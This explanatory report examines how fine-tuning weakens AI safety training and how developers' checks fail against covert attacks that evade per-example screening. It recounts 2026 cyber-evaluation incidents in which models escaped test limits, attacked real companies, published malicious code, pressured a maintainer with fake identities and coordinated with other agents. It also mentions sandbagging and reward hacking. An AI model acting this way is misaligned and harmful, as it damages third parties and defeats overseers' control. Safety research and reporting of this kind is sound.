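Rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. Kazdan and colleagues measured 8.6% for the original GPT-4o, while the figures in Yoon and colleagues imply about 12%, although both papers used sets of 300 harmful requests that have the same name. The two papers used different judges and may have tested different versions of the model. Qi and colleagues were stricter than either in one respect, because they counted only answers that scored at least 5.

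The researchers tested OpenAI's models through its API, so the scores include the effect of any filters OpenAI applied to the requests or answers. Laboratory tests of a bare model don't measure that effect. At least in these tests, any such filters didn't stop most of the harmful answers.

The main limitation is that the newest models these researchers tuned through OpenAI's API belong to the GPT-4.1 family, several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had little choice. In April 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested all four models that OpenAI listed as supporting DPO, and none was newer than GPT-4.1. Newer safety training might survive fine-tuning better, but emergent misalignment was worse in larger models, so the problem won't necessarily disappear as models improve.

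### Tuned models with tools

When a chat model with weakened refusals gives a harmful answer, somebody still has to act on it. If a customer puts the same model in a scaffold, the weakened refusals affect how it uses every tool it has. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its complaints model to reduce over-refusal, then connects it to the shop's email and customer records. If someone asks the model to send every customer's address to a stranger, it is now less likely to refuse and can send the addresses itself.

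OpenAI can't remove the email tool, because it runs on the shop's computers. Safety training would normally be one of the few controls OpenAI still had over the agent's actions, but the shop has altered it by fine-tuning the model.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning weakens safety training in agents. They trained models on harmless examples of agents solving tasks with code, then tested them on harmless and harmful tasks. Two of the models were available only through their developers' services.

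| Result | GPT-4o mini before | GPT-4o mini after | Gemini 2.0 Flash before | Gemini 2.0 Flash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 41.1% | 70.2% | 50.8% | 83.9% |
| Harmful tasks carried out | 30.1% | 42.0% | 50.2% | 77.8% |
| Harmful tasks refused | 40.1% | 37.0% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Both models completed more harmful tasks after the training, but partly for different reasons. GPT-4o mini completed about 12 percentage points more of the harmful tasks but refused only about 3 points fewer. If every task ends in a refusal, a completion or a failed attempt, roughly three quarters of its increase came from failing less often. For Gemini, about 60% of the increase came from fewer refusals.

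An experiment on a model with published weights shows even more clearly that the refusal rate alone is not enough to judge safety. After Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on harmless web tasks, it refused 12.7% of harmful web tasks, up from 3.2%, so a customer who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the agent was safer. But it also carried out 57.1% of the harmful tasks, up from 14.3%, because it had become much better at using websites.

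The harmful compliance rates in the chat experiments are a poor guide to how much harm an agent with the same weights would do, because the agent also needs the skill to finish the task. Customers who tune a model for agent work usually want to improve that skill.

Hahm and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that customers can apply. Their method automatically searches for a short piece of text that makes the agent more likely to refuse harmful tasks. The customer adds this text to the start of the agent's responses, or to the end of the request if the developer's service doesn't allow that. In their tests, this increased refusals by an average of 68.3% for web tasks and 44.6% for programming tasks, with little effect on harmless work. But the customer has to know about the problem and want to fix it.

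*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) examined how a model behaves when nobody asks it to do anything harmful. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of agents using tools. In some records, the agent did things such as shutting down another agent's program or using resources without permission. Dixit then placed the model in a simulated job where it could leak confidential information to serve a goal.

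| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 4.6% |
| Records that include harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records that were harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Even the harmless records more than tripled the rate of leaking. Dixit thinks the model that wrote the records left traces of its instructions throughout them. The traces could be in the wording of the tool names and inputs, or in which tools the agent used and in what order, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

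General safety tests did not detect these differences. Scores for truthfulness and bias fell by similar amounts in all the tuned models, including the one trained on the public dataset, even though that model leaked far less. A customer would have needed to test the model as an agent to see which dataset had done the most harm.

Dixit's exact figures need more support before anyone relies on them. The leaking rates come from a single scenario with one fixed prompt, and the tuned models showed no scheming in the other agent tests. The study also used Llama 3.3, which has published weights, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after OpenAI had tuned and filtered it.

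Neither study gave tools to a model that had been preference-tuned against refusing. The large increases in harmful answers that Yoon and colleagues report therefore come only from chat tests, and it is unclear how many of those answers would turn into completed harmful tasks. The furniture shop's agent combines both changes, since the shop has trained it to refuse less and also wants it to use its tools better.

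## Customer fine-tuning at OpenAI: the safeguards and the closing of the service

OpenAI has several chances to stop a model like the furniture shop's. It can turn the customer away, reject the uploaded examples, add safety examples of its own, test the finished model, and filter the model's traffic. These safeguards stop crude attacks fairly well but are weaker against accidental damage and careful attackers. OpenAI is closing the service, and customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027.

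### Who may train a model

OpenAI opened self-service fine-tuning with GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI. A company can't investigate its customers closely at that scale and still offer self-service.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-4. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune it at the time. The researchers got access through OpenAI's programme for outside testers.

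Vetting keeps out anonymous attackers and makes the remaining customers easier to hold responsible. It doesn't prevent accidental damage from fine-tuning, since an honest customer can cause that and still pass any background check. It also shuts out small businesses and independent researchers who have no relationship with the developer.

### Screening the uploaded examples

Before training starts, OpenAI runs a moderation model over the customer's file. When Halawi and colleagues uploaded openly harmful examples, the moderation model flagged 99% of them and OpenAI refused the job. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to training a model with a customer-written program that scores its answers, describes the same kind of screening for training and test files, and larger files take longer to screen.

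It isn't clear how many flagged examples OpenAI tolerates. Halawi and colleagues describe a rule under which a single one was enough to reject a file, but OpenAI later used the phrase "too many examples" in its rejection message. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless examples, and its errors were independent, a harmless file of 1,000 examples would have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one flagged example. The stricter rule would therefore reject nearly every large file from honest customers. A more tolerant rule would reject fewer harmless files but would sometimes let harmful examples into the training.

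Customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum that their fine-tuning files were wrongly rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who wanted a model to classify political speech had a file rejected, probably because it contained crude language. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user had checked a dataset with OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing, but still couldn't train any GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o model on it. Outsiders can't verify these individual complaints, which don't show how often OpenAI makes such mistakes. But they suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter was stricter than the one it gave customers, so customers couldn't check a file in advance.

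Microsoft screens training data in a similar way on its Azure cloud. When it rejects a job, it names the categories of harm it detected and doesn't charge for the job. That seems a fair way to share the cost of false alarms.

Screening also wouldn't have stopped the preference tuning on harmless questions, because those files contained nothing to flag.

### Adding safety examples

A developer can also mix its own examples into the customer's training data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. This trains the model to refuse while it learns the customer's style, so it is less likely to forget how. Unlike screening, this protects honest customers from weakening the model's refusals by accident.

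Training on extra refusals may also work against what some customers want. If a shop is trying to get rid of needless refusals and the developer chooses the extra examples badly, the model could become overcautious again.

Halawi and colleagues found that added refusal examples don't reliably stop a deliberate attack, because a model can learn to refuse in one context and comply in another. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations similarly gave misaligned answers mainly when asked to format their answers as code. The added examples protect the model only in contexts that resemble them.

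OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, its main guide for customers, doesn't mention adding safety examples. OpenAI may add them without telling customers, but there is no public evidence that it does.

### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI has documented its tests of finished models much better. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company tests every fine-tuned model for safety in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. If more answers fail in a category than its pass mark allows, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. The customer can then change the training data and try again.

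A test like this can catch damage from harmless data because it examines the model instead of the file. That may explain the complaint in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, from a customer who had paid $500 to train a model on a specialised programming language. OpenAI blocked the model for "harassment", and the customer replied that the data contained none. If the block came from the test after training, the model could have failed for harassment even if the customer was right about the data.

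Other failures were OpenAI's fault. The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a model that failed after being retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed earlier. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem.

*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describes a job that finished training in 47 minutes, but the customer never got the model because OpenAI's moderation test then broke down three times. In May 2026, another customer described the same fault with two other base models in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. OpenAI evidently withholds a model when it can't complete the test. This is safer than releasing an untested model, but it means that customers can't use their models when the test breaks down.

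The test also misses some badly weakened models. The researchers who preference-tuned four OpenAI models in 2026 could still use them afterwards, even though the models complied with most harmful requests. If OpenAI tested these models as it describes, they passed. Perhaps the pass marks were lenient, or the test questions differed from the researchers'. OpenAI's guide includes neither the pass marks nor the questions.

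All 13 categories concern what a model writes, so passing is weak evidence of how a model will behave once the customer connects it to tools. The shop's complaints agent could pass every category and still send customers' addresses to a stranger. OpenAI does advise customers to run their own tests for their intended use.

### Classifiers on live traffic

OpenAI's *Safety checks* also describes how the company filters live requests to GPT-5. Classifiers sort requests by risk, and an organisation whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

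When a business has many users, one person's misuse could make all of them lose access. OpenAI can reduce this problem with safety identifiers, codes that show which of a customer's users sent a request. It may block a single identifier for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

Live filtering has a big advantage over testing before release because it checks the questions people actually ask, while a tester has to guess which questions will reveal a problem. But the process OpenAI has documented is for GPT-5, which isn't on its public list of tunable models. For the older models that customers did tune, the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, one research team suspected that OpenAI moderated tuned copies of GPT-4o more strictly than the original.

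### What checks on single items can't see

Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on data that passed OpenAI's screening. Under the conditions they had trained it for, the model complied with 99.4% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In ordinary use it refused all of the same requests, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem. A separate GPT-4 that checked the harmful answers flagged only 4.2% of them.

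The attack made GPT-4 somewhat less capable, and the smaller GPT-3.5 couldn't learn what the attack required. Halawi and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be harder to defend, because they can learn more from the same data.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that part of the problem can't be fixed by improving the classifier. A check that judges each training example or conversation separately, which the paper calls "pointwise", can't detect harm that exists only in the pattern across many items.

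Auditors face the same difficulty when an employee who needs approval to spend more than £1,000 splits a large purchase into many small ones. Each invoice is within the limit, so an auditor who reads them one at a time will approve them all.

The argument can also be put more formally. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the classifier flags example $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The developer rejects a dataset $D$ if the number of flagged examples is greater than some limit $k$:

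$$\sum_{x \in D} f(x) > k$$

Suppose every example in $D$ is one an honest customer might send, and the developer has set the classifier to accept such examples. The sum is then 0, so the developer accepts the dataset whatever its examples teach in combination. Lowering $k$ makes no difference, because the sum is already as low as it can be. The developer could make $f$ stricter, but would then reject honest customers too.

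To test the idea, Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and asked it multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. They also built two monitors stricter than OpenAI's screening, one to look for violations of OpenAI's rules and the other for anything suspicious. They ran their own attacks and the two earlier ones from Halawi and colleagues. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a refusal or a block.

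| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, first | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 28.2% |
| Halawi and colleagues, second | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |
| Davies and colleagues, first | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Davies and colleagues, second | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |

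The monitors blocked most of the answers from the earlier attacks. OpenAI's own screening had also rejected some of the data for one of those attacks. So a developer can defend against published attacks, even ones that worked when researchers first reported them. The monitors blocked almost none of the answers from the newer attacks, as the argument implies.

The experiment is weaker evidence of practical danger. It had only 61 test questions on explosives and 39 on copyright, and the model chose between given answers instead of writing instructions. Davies and colleagues built the explosives set from questions to which three models gave the same answer once the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals, so an attacker could have got the same information without fine-tuning. They don't consider their attack the most practical one available, and they don't expect it to increase risk in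 the short term.

Regardless of these numbers, a developer that checks items only individually has no theoretical guarantee against this kind of attack, however good its classifier becomes.

### Wider checks and narrower access

The natural response is to examine the whole dataset and all of a customer's traffic. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes an AI agent that audits each job by inspecting the dataset and comparing the model before and after training. Such an agent could detect a pattern that no single example reveals.

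It is hard to know what to look for, because a large dataset contains a vast number of possible patterns, nearly all of them harmless, and live traffic mixes suspicious conversations with unrelated ones. Davies and colleagues found that an attacker could make the pattern harder to detect with little loss of accuracy. The paper that proposes the auditing agent also warns that a tuned model can seem harmless in tests and reveal a dangerous ability only under conditions the attacker knows. Wider checks would make attacks more difficult and expensive, but probably not impossible. They would also require the developer to store traffic, which many business customers don't want.

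Another defense is to use classifiers that the customer can't tune, and so can't train to ignore misuse. But a separate classifier may lack the knowledge that the tuned model gained in training. When Halawi and colleagues asked their tuned GPT-4 to judge its own harmful answers, it flagged 99.2% of them, while the untuned model flagged 4.2%. However, an attacker could also train the tuned model to label its harmful answers as safe, so the developer has less reason to trust it than a separate classifier.

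Halawi and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could get around this, because the model may have to represent a harmful subject internally even when its text looks innocent. They couldn't test the idea on GPT-4 because they didn't have the weights, but OpenAI could.

They also recommend that developers limit access to models far more capable than any with published weights. A developer could reserve fine-tuning of such a model for trusted partners and monitor those partners as well. If an attacker can download an equally capable model and train it without checks, a tightly guarded fine-tuning API prevents little harm. The case for limits is therefore strongest for the newest closed models, which OpenAI has in practice kept off its public fine-tuning service.

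### The end of the service

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was closing its customer fine-tuning service. Its current deprecations page gives the dates for new training, and an earlier version, *Deprecations*, lists the October shutdowns.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training by organisations that have never used the service |
| 2 July 2026 | New training by organisations that haven't run a tuned model in the past 60 days |
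| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New training by all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

OpenAI promised in May that customers could keep using their tuned models until the base models were retired. On 14 October it set the retirement date for the four main base models at eight days after training ends. If the furniture shop trained a new version of its complaints model on the last possible day, the shop could use that version for about a week.

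Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that customers got three months' notice, although OpenAI normally promises at least six for generally available models. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason, so the short notice isn't evidence that either applied. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned versions.

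OpenAI explained why it was closing the service in an email to customers, but not on its deprecations page. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting them is "cheaper and faster". OpenAI therefore saw fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for working with coding agents and benefits if customers move away from fine-tuning, but the quotations are from OpenAI.

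The explanation is plausible, because the shop can put its style guide and a few sample replies into the prompt and change them the same day. None of the reasons Sawers quotes concerns safety, so the closing should not be read as an admission that the safeguards had failed.

Whatever the motive, customers who switch to prompting don't change the model's weights, so its safety training stays as OpenAI left it and OpenAI no longer has to test thousands of private variants. The switch can have drawbacks for customers, however. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Digital Matters notes that Luna costs less per token (a word or piece of a word) but reasons before answering by default, which can make it slower and raise the total cost.

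Because OpenAI holds the weights, it can retire every tuned copy on a single day, and customers keep only their training examples.

### Which frontier models customers could tune

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers could fine-tune, but OpenAI's public guides list only three models for supervised fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family, and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI may have let selected customers fine-tune GPT-5 privately, but ordinary customers couldn't do so through the documented service.

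The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared developers in November 2025 and also found that OpenAI customers could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small and already old model, and only through Amazon's Bedrock. Google let customers of Vertex AI, part of its cloud, tune five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time.

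Customers could sometimes fine-tune even the newest closed models. Google evidently judged that its safeguards were good enough for customers to tune its best model, or that the business was worth the risk. The institute notes that Google and Anthropic both had safety measures for tuned models but doesn't assess how well they worked.

Sawers found that both services were still available to business customers in May 2026, so OpenAI's decision was not part of a general withdrawal by the three companies, at least at that point. But Bedrock may not offer tuning for recent Claude models, since Claude 3 Haiku was the only one available for tuning there in the last detailed comparison.

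### Where customers can go

A customer that still needs fine-tuning can move to Google or Amazon, which apply similar checks, or train an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

This has become fairly cheap thanks to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Take a block of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

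$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together $A$ and $B$ contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. The customer trains only these, which takes much less memory, and can store the result in a small file. Davies and colleagues describe OpenAI's own service as using low-rank training too, but there the file stays with OpenAI.

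Customers who don't want to manage the hardware can pay a service such as Tinker to tune an open-weight model on their data, then download the resulting weights. In practice, such a service is much like OpenAI's until the download, which makes a very large difference.

| Control | OpenAI's fine-tuning API | Service that returns the weights | Customer's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who may train | OpenAI | The service | Nobody |
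| Screening the examples | OpenAI | The service | Only the customer |
| Testing the tuned model | OpenAI and the customer | The service, before the download, and the customer | Only the customer |
| Filtering live traffic | OpenAI | The service, but only for copies it runs | Only the customer |
| Withdrawing the model | OpenAI | Nobody, after the download | Nobody but the customer |

The company that originally trained the open-weight model doesn't appear in the table. It may have attached a licence, but the terms are hard to enforce on copies it can't see. Its main technical protection is the model's safety training, which is stored in the weights the customer is now changing. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the open-weight models it compared.

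Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in January 2024 that fine-tuning APIs brought the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Closing such an API removes that added risk from the closed models, but some customers will switch to open models. Malicious customers lose little by switching, since they could already use open models with fewer obstacles. The change may affect honest customers more than they realise. If the furniture shop trains an open model on its own computers and accidentally weakens the model's refusals, nobody will block the model and send the shop a list of failed categories.

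The closure's overall effect on safety depends on how many customers switch to prompting and how many to open weights, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on either. Most customers will probably choose prompting because it is easier. They are most likely to choose open weights if they have a specialised task that prompting can't handle, or enough requests to make a small tuned model cheaper. Some of those models will run in automated systems with tools, where the customer's own limits on access would matter more than the model's refusals.

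## Access for evaluators and researchers: the cyber tests of summer 2026

Safety evaluators, unlike most customers, often need a model's safeguards switched off, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have succeeded, and the first person to find out may be an attacker who later gets past the refusals.

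Developers therefore give selected evaluators more access than they sell to customers. In 2026, several models being tested with reduced safeguards acted against real people and companies. In most of these cases, the developer supplied the model and another organisation ran the network from which it reached the internet.

### What evaluators get, and why

The most limited form of special access is a version of the product with fewer safeguards. An evaluator may get a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or may be allowed to turn off the classifiers. Evaluators also ask to see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it helps them tell whether the model can't do a task or won't.

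Deeper access makes the measurements more precise. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it, while criminals who ask a million times would see it about 3,000 times. But the model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

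$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. An evaluator who can see the probabilities and knows which answer to look for can get the 0.3% from one calculation. Developers usually supply the probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities.

Some problems may not show in a model's answers. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its internal activity could reveal this.

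*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these forms of access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, a switch for the classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Full view of internal activity, fine-tuning with a loss the evaluator defines, direct access to the classifiers |
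| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, design of the safeguards | Deployment settings, methods of the developer's own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

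The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access for evaluators that the European Union's code of practice calls for but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues think the code already requires Level 1 and that developers could offer Level 2 now, though they accept that others may read it differently. Actual access has fallen short of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried Level 3 methods on any closed model.

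Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, or work out a model's size from its log-probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers might carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. The proposed remedies, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file, come mostly from other industries.

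These risks all come from people. The levels describe how far an evaluator can see into a model, but they don't limit what the model can reach from the evaluator's computers. Even Level 1 lets an evaluator switch off the classifiers, and the scheme doesn't stop that evaluator from connecting the model to the internet.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find something, such as a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability.

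In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. The figures for individual models are derived from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

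In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who rejected the code. Agents also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than any technical barrier.

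The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The response was quick, but the alert came up to three days late. It came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

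AISI ran the network, the test machines and the monitoring, so it was in the best position to prevent all this. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have their filters removed. If they were running the models on their own servers, as is usual, they could still have ended any run by refusing its next request. To do so, they would have had to watch the traffic and know which targets were part of the exercise.

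AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so the agents didn't break out of anything. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, failed to revisit the decision as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to stay off outside systems or to leave real people alone, because it assumed their safety training made these instructions unnecessary.

A setup error made some tasks appear impossible within the intended limits, which may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

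### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

In a separate series of tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking skills for several developers, internet access was on by accident. Irregular's challenges also ask a model to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a piece of secret information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company began the review two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into another company. Anthropic found six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

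Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The six runs involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database in use. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
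- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which then ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It had considered early on that this might be the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but it talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

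Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions against concluding much from three incidents. That caution is justified, because each model faced a different task and the research model stopped only after it had broken in.

Other developers' models had gone through the same faulty tests. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside service, and that Meta learned of it from Irregular. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told Google about it in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed a case.

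| Developer | Who ran the test environment | Who discovered the problem | How the model's activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic, in its review of old runs | One model stopped itself, and the public software registry removed another's package |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular | Not reported |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular | The model stopped itself, according to Google |
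| OpenAI | Irregular | Not reported | Not reported |

In tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a model attacked a real organisation with the same name as a fictional target. The design of the tests therefore probably explains these attacks better than any quirk of one company's model.

Anthropic had the records of every run and could have cut off a model partway through an attack, but it usually checked only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished. It couldn't close the internet connection without Irregular's help, and it had no way to remove the package from the 15 systems that had run it. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

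Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these attacks. That seems likely for a plain attempt to break into a company, and it is why evaluators turn the safeguards off. The evaluator's own containment then has to prevent the harm that the classifiers normally prevent.

Meta and Google depended on Irregular to tell them about the incidents. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out about them. Its reasoning is unconvincing because Gemini had already used guessed or exposed passwords to enter three companies' systems. The only control that seems to have worked was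 the model's own training, and it took effect only after the break-ins.

### New conditions for cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It soon restarted its internal tests, but outside organisations had to wait several weeks. By 31 August they were testing again, under conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

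By default, a test must now run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator has to verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that the task can be solved. During the test, a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond those limits, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

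One condition is that evaluators write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the second sentence is false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the simulation. The first sentence still applies. However, some of AISI's agents attacked real targets even though they had not been given the false statement, which suggests that wording isn't enough by itself.

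These conditions are mostly promises by the evaluator. Anthropic can refuse to supply a model to anyone who won't agree, but the evaluator still builds and checks the environment. In its own tests, Anthropic also has a technical control, a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks the action before it runs, and ends the task. When an outside test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

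The conditions don't yet cover all use of models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic is still writing similar conditions for the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.

A test sealed off from the internet is safer but less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download software. AISI hopes to keep some realism by allowing only particular connections. It already did this in its other evaluations, and it will now require a specific reason before connecting any test to the internet.

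Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models were willing to attack because they explained away evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in pursuing a narrow goal. It suspects that flawed training contributed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can teach a model to cheat if a task rewards cheating or can't be done without it. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for this or other problems.

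To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model was willing to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Before that training, the same model behaved much better, as did several public Claude models. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

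### Evaluators inside the company

If an outside evaluator's network is the weak point, the evaluator could work inside the developer's own systems. In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. OpenAI has begun giving these evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The evaluators can also talk to the staff responsible.

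Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Their work includes checking whether training gave models a reason to behave that way, whether models have tried it when OpenAI's staff used them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. If it gets a full view of their internal activity, its access would be close to Level 3, which no outsider had tried on a closed model as of January.

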